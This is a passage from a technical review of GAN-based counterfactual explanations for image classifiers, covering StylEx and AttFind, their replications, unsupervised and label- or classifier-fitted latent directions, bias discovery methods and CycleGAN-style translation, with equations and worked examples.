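Suppose a classifier gives a retinal photograph a 0.95 probability of disease. The loss is about 0.02 if the classifier gives the copy 0.90, but about 2.65 if it gives the copy 0.05. This term therefore penalises the reconstruction gap directly, whereas Latent Shift's autoencoder has nothing that does so.

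### What the two classifier components add

Without the classifier loss, the generator could leave out the features the classifier uses. A spot of 50 pixels covers less than 0.1% of a 256-by-256-pixel image, so leaving it out of the copy adds almost nothing to the pixel term. The adversarial loss may not help either, because a retina without the spot still looks realistic. The developers also worried that the generator might collapse into generating only one of the classes.

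Without the appended logits, the encoder would have to learn which details matter to the classifier and encode them in $w$. Appending the logits lets every StyleSpace coordinate depend directly on the classifier's output, and the developers say this helps StyleSpace contain more attributes that affect the decision. The logits wouldn't be enough alone, since the generator could learn a $B$ close to zero, leaving them with almost no effect. The classifier loss discourages this. How much each component contributes is unknown, because the paper's ablation removes the logits and the classifier loss together.

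The classifier loss compares scores, so any generated image that gets the right score satisfies it. Lang and Mosseri's claim that this loss "guarantees" the image will include subtle details important to the classifier is therefore too strong. Since the generator receives the logits, it could add a typical lesion whenever the disease logit is high, even if the lesion in the actual photograph looks different or lies elsewhere. The loss also trains the generator through the classifier's pixel gradient, so the generator could learn adversarial details. The reconstruction and adversarial losses discourage both problems but don't rule them out.

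### AttFind

Once the generator is trained, a search called AttFind looks for useful coordinates. It starts with a class $y$, a set of images that the classifier assigns to some other class, a threshold $t$ and a maximum number of attributes $M$. Each round has four steps:

1. Take each remaining image $x$ and each coordinate $s$ not yet chosen. Move the coordinate up by a fixed step ($d = +1$) and, separately, down ($d = -1$), and decode the result $\tilde{x}$.
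2. Record how much the logit for class $y$ rose, $\Delta[x, s, d] = \ell_y(\tilde{x}) - \ell_y(x)$, and average this over the remaining images.
3. Choose the coordinate and direction with the highest average.
4. Remove every image whose logit rose by more than $t$ under that one change. AttFind treats these images as explained.

Read literally, step 2 compares the edited image with the real one, so each effect includes that image's reconstruction gap. Because the gap adds the same amount to every coordinate's effect, it can't change which coordinate ranks first, but it can change which images pass the threshold. This is another reason to want a small gap.

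With 250 images and, say, 5,000 coordinates, the first round of the search requires 2.5 million edited images. Later rounds can reuse these results because every edit starts from the same unedited code.

The following example has four images, three coordinates and a threshold of 1. Each cell shows how much the logit rises when the coordinate moves in its better direction.

| Image | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
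|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average over all four | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Average over images 3 and 4 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

AttFind picks $s_1$ first, with an average of 0.90. Changing $s_1$ raises the classifier's score on images 1 and 2 by more than 1, so both leave the set of unexplained images. On images 3 and 4, $s_2$ averages 0.85 and $s_3$ averages 0.05. AttFind therefore picks $s_2$ next, although $s_3$ had the higher average at the start. Image 3 then leaves the set, and image 4 remains unexplained.

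Removing images in this way keeps the list varied. If $s_1$ and $s_3$ were two ways of drawing the same moustache, listing both would be redundant. But $s_3$ might be a separate cue that matters for the same images, perhaps a shortcut that accompanies a real sign of disease, and with $M = 2$ an auditor would never see it. An attribute's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it, even when the generator can draw it well.

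The ranking also depends on how the generator scales its coordinates, as in Latent Shift. AttFind moves every coordinate by a fixed amount, so a coordinate that changes the whole face will tend to rank above one that slightly thickens an eyebrow.

### When the search stops, and what it throws away

According to the text of *Explaining in Style*, AttFind repeats until no images are left or it has found $M$ attributes. In the pseudocode, however, the loop runs while $|S_y| < M$ *or* $|X| > 0$, where $S_y$ is the set of chosen coordinates and $X$ the set of remaining images. It therefore stops only when no images are left and it has found at least $M$ attributes.

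With $M = 2$, the procedure described in the text stops after $s_2$ in this example. The pseudocode continues because image 4 remains. It picks $s_3$, which raises image 4 by only 0.1, and then has no coordinates left while the loop condition still holds. If the images ran out first, it would have to average over an empty set. Changing "or" to "and" makes the pseudocode match the text, which is almost certainly what the developers meant.

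AttFind also discards any coordinate that raises the average score whether it is increased or decreased. For example, if increasing a coordinate raises the logit by 0.6 on average and decreasing it raises the logit by 0.4, the pseudocode sets both averages to zero, because a viewer could not draw a conclusion such as "more of this makes the image look more like a dog". Such a coordinate may degrade the image whenever it leaves its usual value, and the classifier may be responding to that damage.

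However, this rule can exclude real cues, because a classifier could respond to departures from the middle of a range in either direction. For example, if very dark and very bright X-rays both tended to come from sicker patients, a classifier might raise its abnormality score for either. AttFind would then discard exposure as a cue.

The published version of the paper looks for changes to an image that raise the classifier's score for class $y$. An earlier version started from images that the classifier assigned to $y$ and looked for changes that lowered the score. The difference matters little with two classes, because moving away from "cat" means moving towards "dog". But the published version added a bird classifier with 200 classes, where an image that stops looking like one species could end up as any of the other 199.

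### Explaining one image

An attribute that works well on average may have no effect on a particular image. For example, adding glasses can't change much on a face that already has them. *Explaining in Style* therefore offers two ways to choose attributes for a single image.

Independent selection changes one attribute at a time, measures the effect on this image, and shows the strongest few as separate pictures. For image 1 in the example, it would show $s_1$ (2.0) and then $s_3$ (1.2), assuming $s_3$ is available. The paper describes choosing among the attributes AttFind has already found, so $s_3$ might be missing here too. Lang and Mosseri describe searching all the StyleSpace coordinates for the given image, which would find $s_3$.

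Subset selection changes several attributes together. It changes the most influential attribute first, then measures the remaining ones again with that change in place and adds the best of them, repeating until the classifier's prediction changes. This avoids trying all $2^k$ combinations of $k$ attributes. Suppose image 4 needs a rise of 0.35 to cross into class $y$. Neither $s_2$ (0.3) nor $s_3$ (0.1) is enough alone. Together they would be enough if their effects added up, but they may not, so the program has to measure $s_3$ again after changing $s_2$.

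The developers demonstrate independent selection on a photograph of a face, with a classifier of perceived age. Five attributes each changed the output considerably, and they weren't the ones with the largest average effect across many faces. The developers demonstrate subset selection on an image of a leaf, where three changes each affected the output only a little but together switched the classification between "sick" and "healthy".

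The two methods support different conclusions. A strong single attribute suggests that changing that feature alone would change the classifier's output. If it takes three weak attributes to change the output, this shows only that the combination is sufficient, and a greedy search may miss a smaller or more natural one.

### The attributes it found

The developers tested seven classifiers. Two used photographs of animal faces, one to tell cats from dogs and the other to identify species of wild cat. Two used portraits from the Flickr-Faces-HQ collection, one to predict perceived gender and the other perceived age. The other three distinguished healthy leaves from sick ones, retinal photographs with diabetic macular oedema (DME, a swelling of the central retina) from those without it, and 200 species of bird from one another. The classifiers used MobileNet, a compact network design, and were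 at least 95% accurate on their test images.

AttFind returns numbered coordinates, which people then have to name. For perceived age, the four with the largest average effects were those that van de Geijn and colleagues labelled skin pigmentation, eyebrow thickness, glasses, and dark or white hair. White hair is an unsurprising sign of age, and glasses are a plausible one. An auditor would want to follow up on skin pigmentation, since it raises the possibility that the classifier treats people differently by skin colour, but the edit may equally be a change in lighting. When volunteers described what they believed was changing, their most common words were "bright", "skin" and "light", though a majority did not agree on any of them.

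For the leaf classifier, the attributes were the leaf's base colour and a rotten tip. For the retinal classifier, the project page for *Explaining in Style* lists exudates (fatty deposits from leaking blood vessels) and cotton wool spots (pale patches caused by damage to the nerve layer). Hard exudates are a well-known marker of DME. The exudates are the most encouraging result, because they are small and a generator could easily leave them out. For the bird classifier, the developers show four attributes each for Brewer's blackbird and the yellow-bellied flycatcher, and report that these correspond to features in the dataset's own taxonomy.

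The developers took the top attributes from AttFind rather than choosing them by hand, which removes one obvious source of bias. But to illustrate each attribute, they looked for an image in each class on which the change had a significant effect, so the figures show what an attribute does when it works well. The figures also leave out misclassified images, as van de Geijn and colleagues noted, though these are the ones someone checking a classifier would most want explained.

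### Two attempts to rebuild StylEx

Two teams published replications under the same title in May 2022, one led by van de Geijn and the other by van der Vleuten, Radusinović and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*. The studies have separate code and different experiments, but their shared title makes them easy to mistake for one study.

Both teams had to write their own training code. The developers had released a notebook that ran AttFind on a trained model, but they told van de Geijn and colleagues they couldn't share the training code because it depended on internal software. The paper also left out the training settings and the source of the age and gender labels, which the Flickr-Faces-HQ collection doesn't officially include. In their post, Lang and Mosseri mention weights for the GANs in the paper, but van de Geijn and colleagues found only one trained model, for perceived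 age.

They first rebuilt that model in PyTorch, a different software framework, and copied the released weights into it. AttFind then returned the same top four attributes from 250 faces. This confirms that the search works as described and that the result doesn't depend on one framework, but it doesn't test the training method, because the weights were the developers' own. There was also a small discrepancy for one face, where the paper's figure gives a probability of 17% but both the rebuilt classifier and the released notebook gave 39%.

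Training from scratch went less well. The original training had taken about a week on eight graphics processors. Van de Geijn and colleagues had a single processor on a free service, so they trained on handwritten eights and nines at 32 by 32 pixels instead of photographs at 256 by 256. They couldn't use a lower resolution without rewriting the LPIPS network. A run of 50,000 steps took nine hours. The reconstruction loss often got stuck for long periods, and some runs never recovered.

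They also tried two training schedules that the developers had described to them. In one, the generator receives only codes from the encoder. In the other, it alternates between these and random codes, and only the adversarial loss applies to the random codes. Only the first schedule converged, and they didn't know which one the developers had used for the published results.

In the run that converged, the classifier labelled every digit as an eight. The appended output therefore carried no useful information about the image, and the classifier loss had nothing to preserve. The team described the model as "effectively trained without a classifier". It could reproduce digits, but it did not test the central idea in StylEx, and the team ran out of time to apply AttFind to it.

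The other replication, by Van der Vleuten and colleagues, came closer to a full test. They trained new models on three datasets, again at reduced resolution, and found that the attributes could flip the classifiers' decisions and that people could identify the attributes "to a certain degree". They warn that the lower resolution and poorer image quality prevent a direct comparison with the original figures. Their results give the method moderate support and are the best independent evidence from 2022 that the training works outside Google.

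They also measured how realistic the counterfactuals were, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a recognition network and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

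The subscripts $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated, and a lower value means the two sets are more alike. The FID rose as the team changed more attributes to make each counterfactual.

Some of that rise may be harmless. FID compares whole collections of images, so adding glasses and white hair to every portrait would raise it even if each portrait looked perfect. But FID would also rise if the edits pushed the generator towards combinations it never learned to produce, such as a beard colour that doesn't match the hair. The classifier wasn't trained on such pictures either, and its response to them may have little to do with the attributes. A flip after one or two changes is therefore easier to trust than a flip after ten, the limit the StylEx developers allowed when they counted how many images they could flip.

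## Can a GAN trained without the classifier supply the directions?

StylEx requires training a new generator for every classifier, which takes a lot of computing. An ordinary GAN needs training only once for each kind of image, and researchers have released good ones for faces, cats and cars. If such a GAN can make the changes a classifier responds to, someone explaining the classifier only has to find the right directions. Most methods for finding them come from photo editing. Some don't use the classifier at all. Others fit a direction to labels or to the classifier's scores, or edit images and check how the score changes.

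### Directions found without labels

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. For a StyleGAN, their program draws a million random codes, computes the intermediate code $w_i$ for each, and finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $C$:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - \bar{w})(w_i - \bar{w})^\top, \qquad C\,v_k = \sigma_k^2\, v_k.$$

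The direction $v_1$ has the largest variance $\sigma_1^2$, $v_2$ the next largest, and so on. Computing the directions takes about two minutes on a good desktop computer. A user edits an image by adding a chosen amount of each direction, $w' = w + \sum_k x_k v_k$.

In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first few components controlled large changes such as apparent gender and head rotation. The first 100 of the 512 components accounted for 85% of the variance, and the rest made small adjustments to shape and tone.

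SeFa, short for Semantic Factorization, doesn't even need to sample codes. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, start from the first step of the generator, which is usually a linear map plus a constant, $G_1(z) = Az + b$. Moving the code by $\alpha n$ changes the output of this step by $\alpha A n$, whatever the starting image. They therefore look for the direction of unit length that changes it most:

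$$\max_{n^\top n = 1} \lVert A n \rVert_2^2.$$

Setting the derivative of $n^\top A^\top A n - \lambda(n^\top n - 1)$ to zero gives $A^\top A\, n = \lambda n$. The best directions are the eigenvectors of $A^\top A$ with the largest eigenvalues, which a computer finds in under a second. For a StyleGAN, $A$ holds the weights that turn $w$ into StyleSpace coordinates. *OptGAN* (2022) points out that SeFa is approximately PCA on the generator's weights, while GANSpace is PCA on its codes.

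Both methods rank directions by how much they change something inside the generator, which says little about their effect on a classifier. Moving one standard deviation along component $v_k$ changes the classifier's logit $\ell$ by roughly

$$\Delta \ell_k \approx \sigma_k\; v_k^\top \nabla_w\, \ell(G(w)).$$

GANSpace ranks components by $\sigma_k$ alone. Suppose that, in a GAN trained on retinal photographs, the first component shifts the overall colour, with $\sigma_1 = 10$ and a slope of 0.01 logits per unit. Component 300 adds small fatty deposits, with $\sigma_{300} = 0.5$ and a slope of 4 logits per unit. A step of $\sigma_k$ then changes the logit by 0.1 for the colour component and by 2 for the deposits, yet the deposits rank 299 places lower. Testing every component on the classifier and ranking them by the results would fix the order, but PCA would then supply only the candidates.

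In one real example, Shen and Zhou report that SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses because they are "not a large variation". The closest direction was the one the researchers had already labelled as gender. Moving along it raised a separate network's scores for glasses by 0.09, maleness by 0.55 and age by 0.46. Glasses were among the four strongest attributes that StylEx found for its perceived-age classifier, so a cue can be important for a classifier even when it is a minor variation for the generator.

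Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, use a criterion other than size. They train a matrix $A$, whose columns are $K$ candidate directions, together with a second network called the reconstructor. The generator stays fixed. At each step the program picks a direction $k$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, and generates one image from $z$ and another from $z + \varepsilon A e_k$, where $e_k$ selects column $k$. The reconstructor receives the pair and guesses both choices, and training minimises

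$$\mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\left[L_{cl}(k, \hat{k}) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon}|\right].$$

The first term is the usual classification loss for the guess $\hat{k}$. Training also updates $A$, so the directions shift towards changes that are easy to tell apart, and many of these turned out to be changes a person could name. One direction removed the background, which Voynov and Babenko hadn't thought to look for. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) applies the method to medical images, on the grounds that meaningful directions need not be at right angles to one another. But a change that is easy to recognise may still have no effect on the classifier.

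These directions also reflect correlations in the training photographs. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and that rotating a dog often opened its mouth. If a classifier's score changed along the "sporty" direction, the cause could be the car or the road. Some edits had no effect on certain images. The direction for wrinkles aged adult faces but had no significant effect on a child's, so if a classifier's score for the child stayed the same, we couldn't tell whether the classifier uses wrinkles.

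Restricting an edit to some of the generator's layers helps to separate attributes. The second principal component for faces changed both head rotation and gender, but when applied to only the first three layers, it rotated the head with less change in gender. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, still found GANSpace's edits highly entangled in some cases. They got less entangled edits by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent factors.

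### Directions fitted to labels

Labels let a user ask for a particular attribute. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced InterFaceGAN, which generates 500,000 faces and uses a separate network to score each one for an attribute such as smiling. It then takes 70% of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fits a hyperplane, a flat boundary in latent space, that separates the codes of the two groups. The direction is the unit vector $n$ perpendicular to this boundary, and the edited code is $z + \alpha n$.

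The boundaries correctly classified at least 95% of the held-out clear cases. Across the random faces overall, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for head pose.

Several of the directions overlapped. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same, and it was 0.49 for age and gender and 0.52 for gender and glasses. Shen and colleagues think this partly reflects the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often. To change attribute 1 without attribute 2, they subtract the overlap:

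$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\, n_2.$$

This worked on the random codes $z$ but not on StyleGAN's intermediate codes $w$. In $w$, moving along the age direction also added glasses. The two directions were already almost perpendicular, so there was hardly any overlap to subtract. Nearly perpendicular directions can therefore still change the same visible feature.

Wu and colleagues select single StyleSpace coordinates and typically need only 10 to 30 example images. For each example $e$, they measure how far coordinate $u$ lies from its average over all generated images, in standard deviations:

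$$\delta_u^e = \frac{s_u^e - \mu_u}{\sigma_u}, \qquad \theta_u = \frac{|\operatorname{mean}_e(\delta_u^e)|}{\operatorname{std}_e(\delta_u^e)}.$$

The relevance score $\theta_u$ is high when the coordinate shifts by a similar amount in all the examples. A coordinate with a mean shift of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5 scores 3, while one with a mean shift of 2 and a spread of 2 scores 1.

Wu and colleagues found at least one single-coordinate control for 16 of 26 facial attributes, and for 14 of those 16 the top-ranked coordinate was a correct control. They found none for the other ten, which included "Young". Their edits were less entangled than those of GANSpace and InterFaceGAN. For example, when GANSpace turned hair grey, it also aged the face.

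However, $\theta_u$ measures only association. If most of the grey-haired people in the examples wear glasses, coordinates for glasses will score highly too. To explain a classifier this way, one would use images it assigns to one class as the examples. A coordinate could then score highly without affecting the classifier's output.

Larger sets of labels don't remove this problem. Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) show in *Explainability Requires Interactivity* that a "makeup" direction learned from many labelled faces also altered face shape and facial hair.

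In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) fitted directions to labels in the latent space of a chest X-ray autoencoder. They encoded 250 X-rays labelled with a finding and 250 without it, and trained a linear classifier to separate the codes. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is called a concept vector. Adding it to an X-ray's code should exaggerate the finding, and subtracting it should reduce the finding. Vectors for atelectasis from two hospital collections, each averaged over several batches, had a cosine similarity of 0.41, while random vectors gave values close to 0. The direction therefore depends partly on the finding and partly on the collection.

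They then repeated the overlap test Cohen and colleagues had used for Latent Shift. For cardiomegaly, the averaged vector from one collection reached an overlap of 0.363, against 0.286 for Latent Shift. It did worse on the other four findings, including atelectasis (0.039 against 0.096) and effusion (0.050 against 0.143). Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder reproduces small features poorly, and that location matters. The heart is in roughly the same place in every X-ray, whereas a nodule can be anywhere in the lungs. A concept vector is the same for every patient, while Latent Shift computes a new gradient for each image and so can adapt to the location.

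A more basic reason not to treat these pictures as explanations of a classifier is that the concept vector comes from the dataset's labels and the autoencoder. It would be the same for a good classifier, a bad one, or one that relied entirely on a shortcut. The vector could still be useful as a probe if someone measured how each classifier's score changed along it.

### Directions fitted to the classifier

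Schutte, Moindrot and colleagues (2021), in *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images*, replaced the labels with the classifier's own output. They train an ordinary StyleGAN2 on medical images, generate new images from random codes $w$, and run the classifier on them. A logistic regression then learns to predict the classifier's decision from the code:

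$$\tilde{f}(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a^\top w + b)}}.$$

The weight vector $a$ is the direction, and $G(w + \lambda a)$ is the counterfactual. An encoder, trained separately on generated images, maps real images to their latent codes. Unlike Latent Shift, the method needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

The first classifier graded osteoarthritis in knee X-rays and had an AUC of 89%. The regression on the codes reached 80%, so a single straight direction missed some of the information. Moving along the direction narrowed the joint space and added bony spurs, both known signs of the disease. For one patient, the sequence resembled the real X-rays taken over the next six years. The second classifier detected tumour cells in lymph node tissue with an AUC of 92%, and the regression reached 95%. The edits made tumour cells appear and immune cells disappear, but the generator couldn't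 reproduce the original tissue images accurately.

The experiments do not establish Schutte and colleagues' conclusion that the classifiers had learned clinically relevant features. A regression can separate two features only if they sometimes vary independently, and joint narrowing and bony spurs tend to get worse together. A classifier that used only the narrowing could therefore give a direction that changed both. The resemblance to the patient's later X-rays is good evidence that the generator had learned how the disease progresses, but weaker evidence of which part of that progression the classifier used.

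Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, train a direction on the effect of the edit itself. Their generator is BigGAN, which makes images of many kinds of object, and their scoring network, MemNet, predicts how memorable a picture is. They search for a single direction $\theta$ such that moving the code by $\alpha\theta$ raises the score by $\alpha$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\left[\big(f(G(z + \alpha\theta)) - f(G(z)) - \alpha\big)^2\right].$$

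The slope between the requested and the actual change was 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. The edits simultaneously enlarged and centred the object, made it rounder, removed clutter and brightened the colours.

GANalyze also tested the edited images on people, who watched a stream of pictures and pressed a key when one repeated. The odds of recognising a repeat roughly doubled between the lowest and highest settings, so the direction did change how memorable the pictures were. But the changes always occurred together, so the direction didn't show which of them mattered to MemNet. *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) extends the idea to several distinct directions per property. In its comparison on memorability, the slope was 0.90, against 0.52 for GANalyze.

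### Searching for an unknown bias

A single direction that raises the score most is likely to show the obvious. For a gender classifier, it will turn men into women. An auditor usually wants to know what else affects the output, and Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, designed a search for that. They represent an attribute by a hyperplane in latent space, generate $N$ images along the perpendicular direction $w_b$, and add up the changes in the classifier's probability $p_i$ from each image to the next:

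$$\mathcal{L}_V = -\log \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |p_{i+1} - p_i|.$$

Minimising this loss makes the total change large. It doesn't matter whether each change is an increase or a decrease, so the sequence of probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 counts as a strong effect. The method could find a cue that raises the probability when shifted either way, which AttFind would discard.

To steer the search away from the obvious answer, they add a penalty for overlap with the direction of the target attribute, $w_t$, and with those of any attributes already known, $w_k$:

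$$\mathcal{L}_\perp = w_b^\top w_t + \sum_k w_b^\top w_k.$$

As written, this formula rewards a direction exactly opposite to a known one, so it needs absolute values or squares to work as described.

Li and Xu first tried to recover biases they had planted by training classifiers on skewed sets of simple images, for instance with more large hearts than small squares. They compared the direction they found with the correct one. Across 480 combinations of attributes and generators, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.23 on one dataset and 0.17 on the other, where 1 would be a perfect match. The overlap with the target attribute was lower, at 0.10 and 0.13.

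For gender classifiers on faces, the correct direction had to be estimated, and the cosine was 0.06 for one collection and 0.17 for the other. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, so the first result is only slightly better than chance.

The generated images are more persuasive than the cosine similarities. After using the penalty to exclude age, glasses, pose and smiling, Li and Xu found that lighting and baldness affected the gender classifiers. Without the penalty, they found that a cat classifier responded to the shade of the fur, a bedroom classifier to the number of beds, and a tower classifier to whether the tower was the Eiffel Tower. Few people would have thought to test for these attributes. But the face experiments used StyleGAN's intermediate codes, where Shen and colleagues had found an age direction that added glasses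 even though it was perpendicular to the glasses direction. So the penalty can't guarantee that changing a newly found attribute leaves the excluded ones unchanged.

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) describes ZOOM, a system in which the user names the candidate attributes in words. It relies on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. For "eyeglasses", the system takes CLIP's representation of a phrase such as "a face with eyeglasses" and subtracts its representation of "a face". It then converts the difference into a StyleSpace direction, using a table of how each coordinate changes CLIP's representation of the image. Finally, it adjusts the strength of each direction to push the classifier towards the wrong answer, with penalties for changing the image too much or changing the correct label, as removing the glasses would do when testing a glasses classifier.

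To test whether ZOOM could find planted biases, its developers trained an age classifier on faces in which nearly all the young people, and almost none of the others, had a fringe. ZOOM ranked the fringe as the attribute with the greatest effect, and it also recovered a planted link with lipstick. This is some of the best evidence that a GAN trained without the classifier can reveal a cue the classifier uses. The evidence is limited, though, because the fringe was already on the user's list and a face GAN can easily generate one.

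Some of the smaller effects reported for ZOOM may come from its generator. When the developers repeated the fringe test with a GAN trained on labelled attributes, the fringe still ranked first but the other attributes mattered less. They explain this by the second GAN's lower entanglement. They also acknowledge that the results depend on the range of the StyleGAN and any biases in CLIP.

Kirchler and colleagues have a person do the search by mixing features from different faces in a StyleGAN2 and watching the classifier's score. They found that darker skin moved a smile classifier towards "not smiling" and more makeup moved it towards "smiling", even when the mouth was almost unchanged. Heatmaps of the same classifier had highlighted mainly the mouth. A person can reject an edit that changes the wrong feature but, as Kirchler and colleagues admit, can't always separate skin tone from lighting.

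### Comparing an ordinary GAN with StylEx

*Explaining in Style* directly tests whether the classifier needs to take part in training. It compares the flip rates of three versions, using 1,000 random images for each classifier. The flip rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes when the program alters up to ten attributes. The first version picks coordinates in an ordinary StyleGAN2 by Wu and colleagues' association score. The second also uses an ordinary StyleGAN2, but picks coordinates with AttFind, which changes each one and measures the effect on the classifier. The third is the full StylEx, which uses AttFind and classifier-specific training.

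| Classifier | Association score, ordinary GAN | AttFind, ordinary GAN | Full StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease (DME) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

On faces, nearly all of the improvement came from the AttFind search. For perceived age, AttFind raised the flip rate by 76 percentage points, and classifier-specific training added 0.9, which is about what chance could produce with 1,000 images. The ordinary GAN could already generate the relevant features, but the coordinates chosen by the association score mostly did not change the classifier's output. This is to be expected, because the score is computed without testing edits on the classifier.

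Training the GAN with the classifier was essential for the retinal images, because the ordinary GAN had collapsed into drawing only healthy eyes and no search through its coordinates could have helped. For wild cats, this training added 48 points, compared with 7 from the AttFind search. The search contributed more for leaves, adding 44 points to the training's 33.

The developers attribute the pattern to the size of the cues, which are subtle and local in leaves and retinas. That is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways. For example, the face photographs are carefully aligned, which makes them easier for any GAN to learn. Six classifiers are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

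The result for cats and dogs depends heavily on the limit of ten attributes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten changes are usually too few. With a limit of 40, the full system flipped the classification of 94% of the images. ZOOM's flip rates also depended on how many attributes the search could use. For its perceived-age classifier, adding beard, smiling and lipstick to the list raised the rate from 62% to 91%.

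The comparison leaves out the directions that Schutte et al. and Goetschalckx et al. fit to a classifier's scores. These directions might have done much better than the association score on the same ordinary GAN, but with several features changing at once.

A flip also doesn't show that the classifier uses the attribute on real images. A leaf classifier might respond strongly to purple leaves even if no leaf in the collection is purple, and an edit that turned leaves purple would count as a success. The visible attribute might not even cause the flip, because the same edit could add a faint pattern that the classifier is sensitive to. Classifier-specific training could teach a generator to add such patterns, so part of the full StylEx's lead could come from them. Checking would require real photographs that differ in the attribute and little else, and the flip rates don't include that check.

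## How do image-to-image translation GANs explain a classifier?

The methods so far search for a useful change to an image's latent code, whereas a translation GAN learns the change during training. It can then redraw a healthy X-ray as a diseased one in a single pass, and the difference between the two images is the explanation. Some translation GANs learn what counts as "diseased" from the labels in a dataset and others from a classifier's scores, and what the difference explains depends on which source was used.

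### CycleGAN

Most of this work builds on CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. They wanted to turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras, but no matched pairs exist that show the same animal as both. Medical researchers have a similar problem because they rarely have two X-rays of one patient that differ only in the disease.

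Let $A$ be a set of healthy X-rays and $B$ a set of diseased ones. CycleGAN trains a generator $G_{AB}$ that redraws healthy X-rays as diseased and a generator $G_{BA}$ that does the reverse. It also trains a discriminator $D_B$ to tell real diseased X-rays from those $G_{AB}$ made, and a discriminator $D_A$ that does the same for healthy ones.

The discriminators alone would allow too much. $G_{AB}$ could satisfy $D_B$ by turning each healthy X-ray into a convincing diseased X-ray of a different person. The cycle loss discourages this by requiring that a round trip return the original picture:

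$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in A}\lVert G_{BA}(G_{AB}(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y \in B}\lVert G_{AB}(G_{BA}(y)) - y\rVert_1.$$

The full objective adds this, with a weight $\lambda$, to the two adversarial losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv}(G_{AB}, D_B) + \mathcal{L}_{adv}(G_{BA}, D_A) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{cyc}.$$

The classifier $f$ doesn't appear in these formulas. If the sets come from doctors' labels, CycleGAN learns how labelled-healthy images differ from labelled-diseased ones, and it would produce the same pictures for any classifier. Suppose pacemakers are more common in $B$. Drawing them on some healthy chests would then help the generator fool $D_B$, even if pacemakers don't affect $f$'s output. The pictures therefore show cues that a classifier could have learned from the data, and finding out which ones $f$ did learn takes further work.

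### Networks trained on labels

In *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) deliberately left out the classifier. They wanted to find all the visible effects of a disease, and argued that a classifier is a poor guide to these because it can predict the label without using all the evidence. If one lesion is enough, the classifier may learn to ignore the others, and a heatmap of its evidence will miss them.

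Their network $M$ takes a diseased image and outputs a map to add to it, so that $x + M(x)$ looks healthy. It trains against a critic $D$, a discriminator that returns an unbounded score instead of a probability:

$$\min_M \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{healthy}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{diseased}}[D(x + M(x))] + \lambda\,\lVert M(x)\rVert_1.$$

The last term keeps the map small. This does the job of the cycle loss, so the method needs only one generator.

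They first tested it on artificial images of blurred noise. Each "diseased" image had a square in the centre and a second square in either the lower right or the upper left. The map had a correlation of 0.94 with the true squares, compared with 0.48 for the best heatmap they tried. Heatmaps based on the classifier's gradients mostly marked the edges of the central square, which appeared in every "diseased" image and was enough to classify it correctly.

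The map with both squares shows the disease correctly, but it would probably be wrong as an explanation of the classifier, since the gradients suggest that the classifier ignored the outer squares. This evidence isn't conclusive, because another, coarser heatmap method usually marked both squares. But the experiment shows that a network can display the disease correctly and still fail to explain the classifier, because it may mark signs of disease that the classifier doesn't use.

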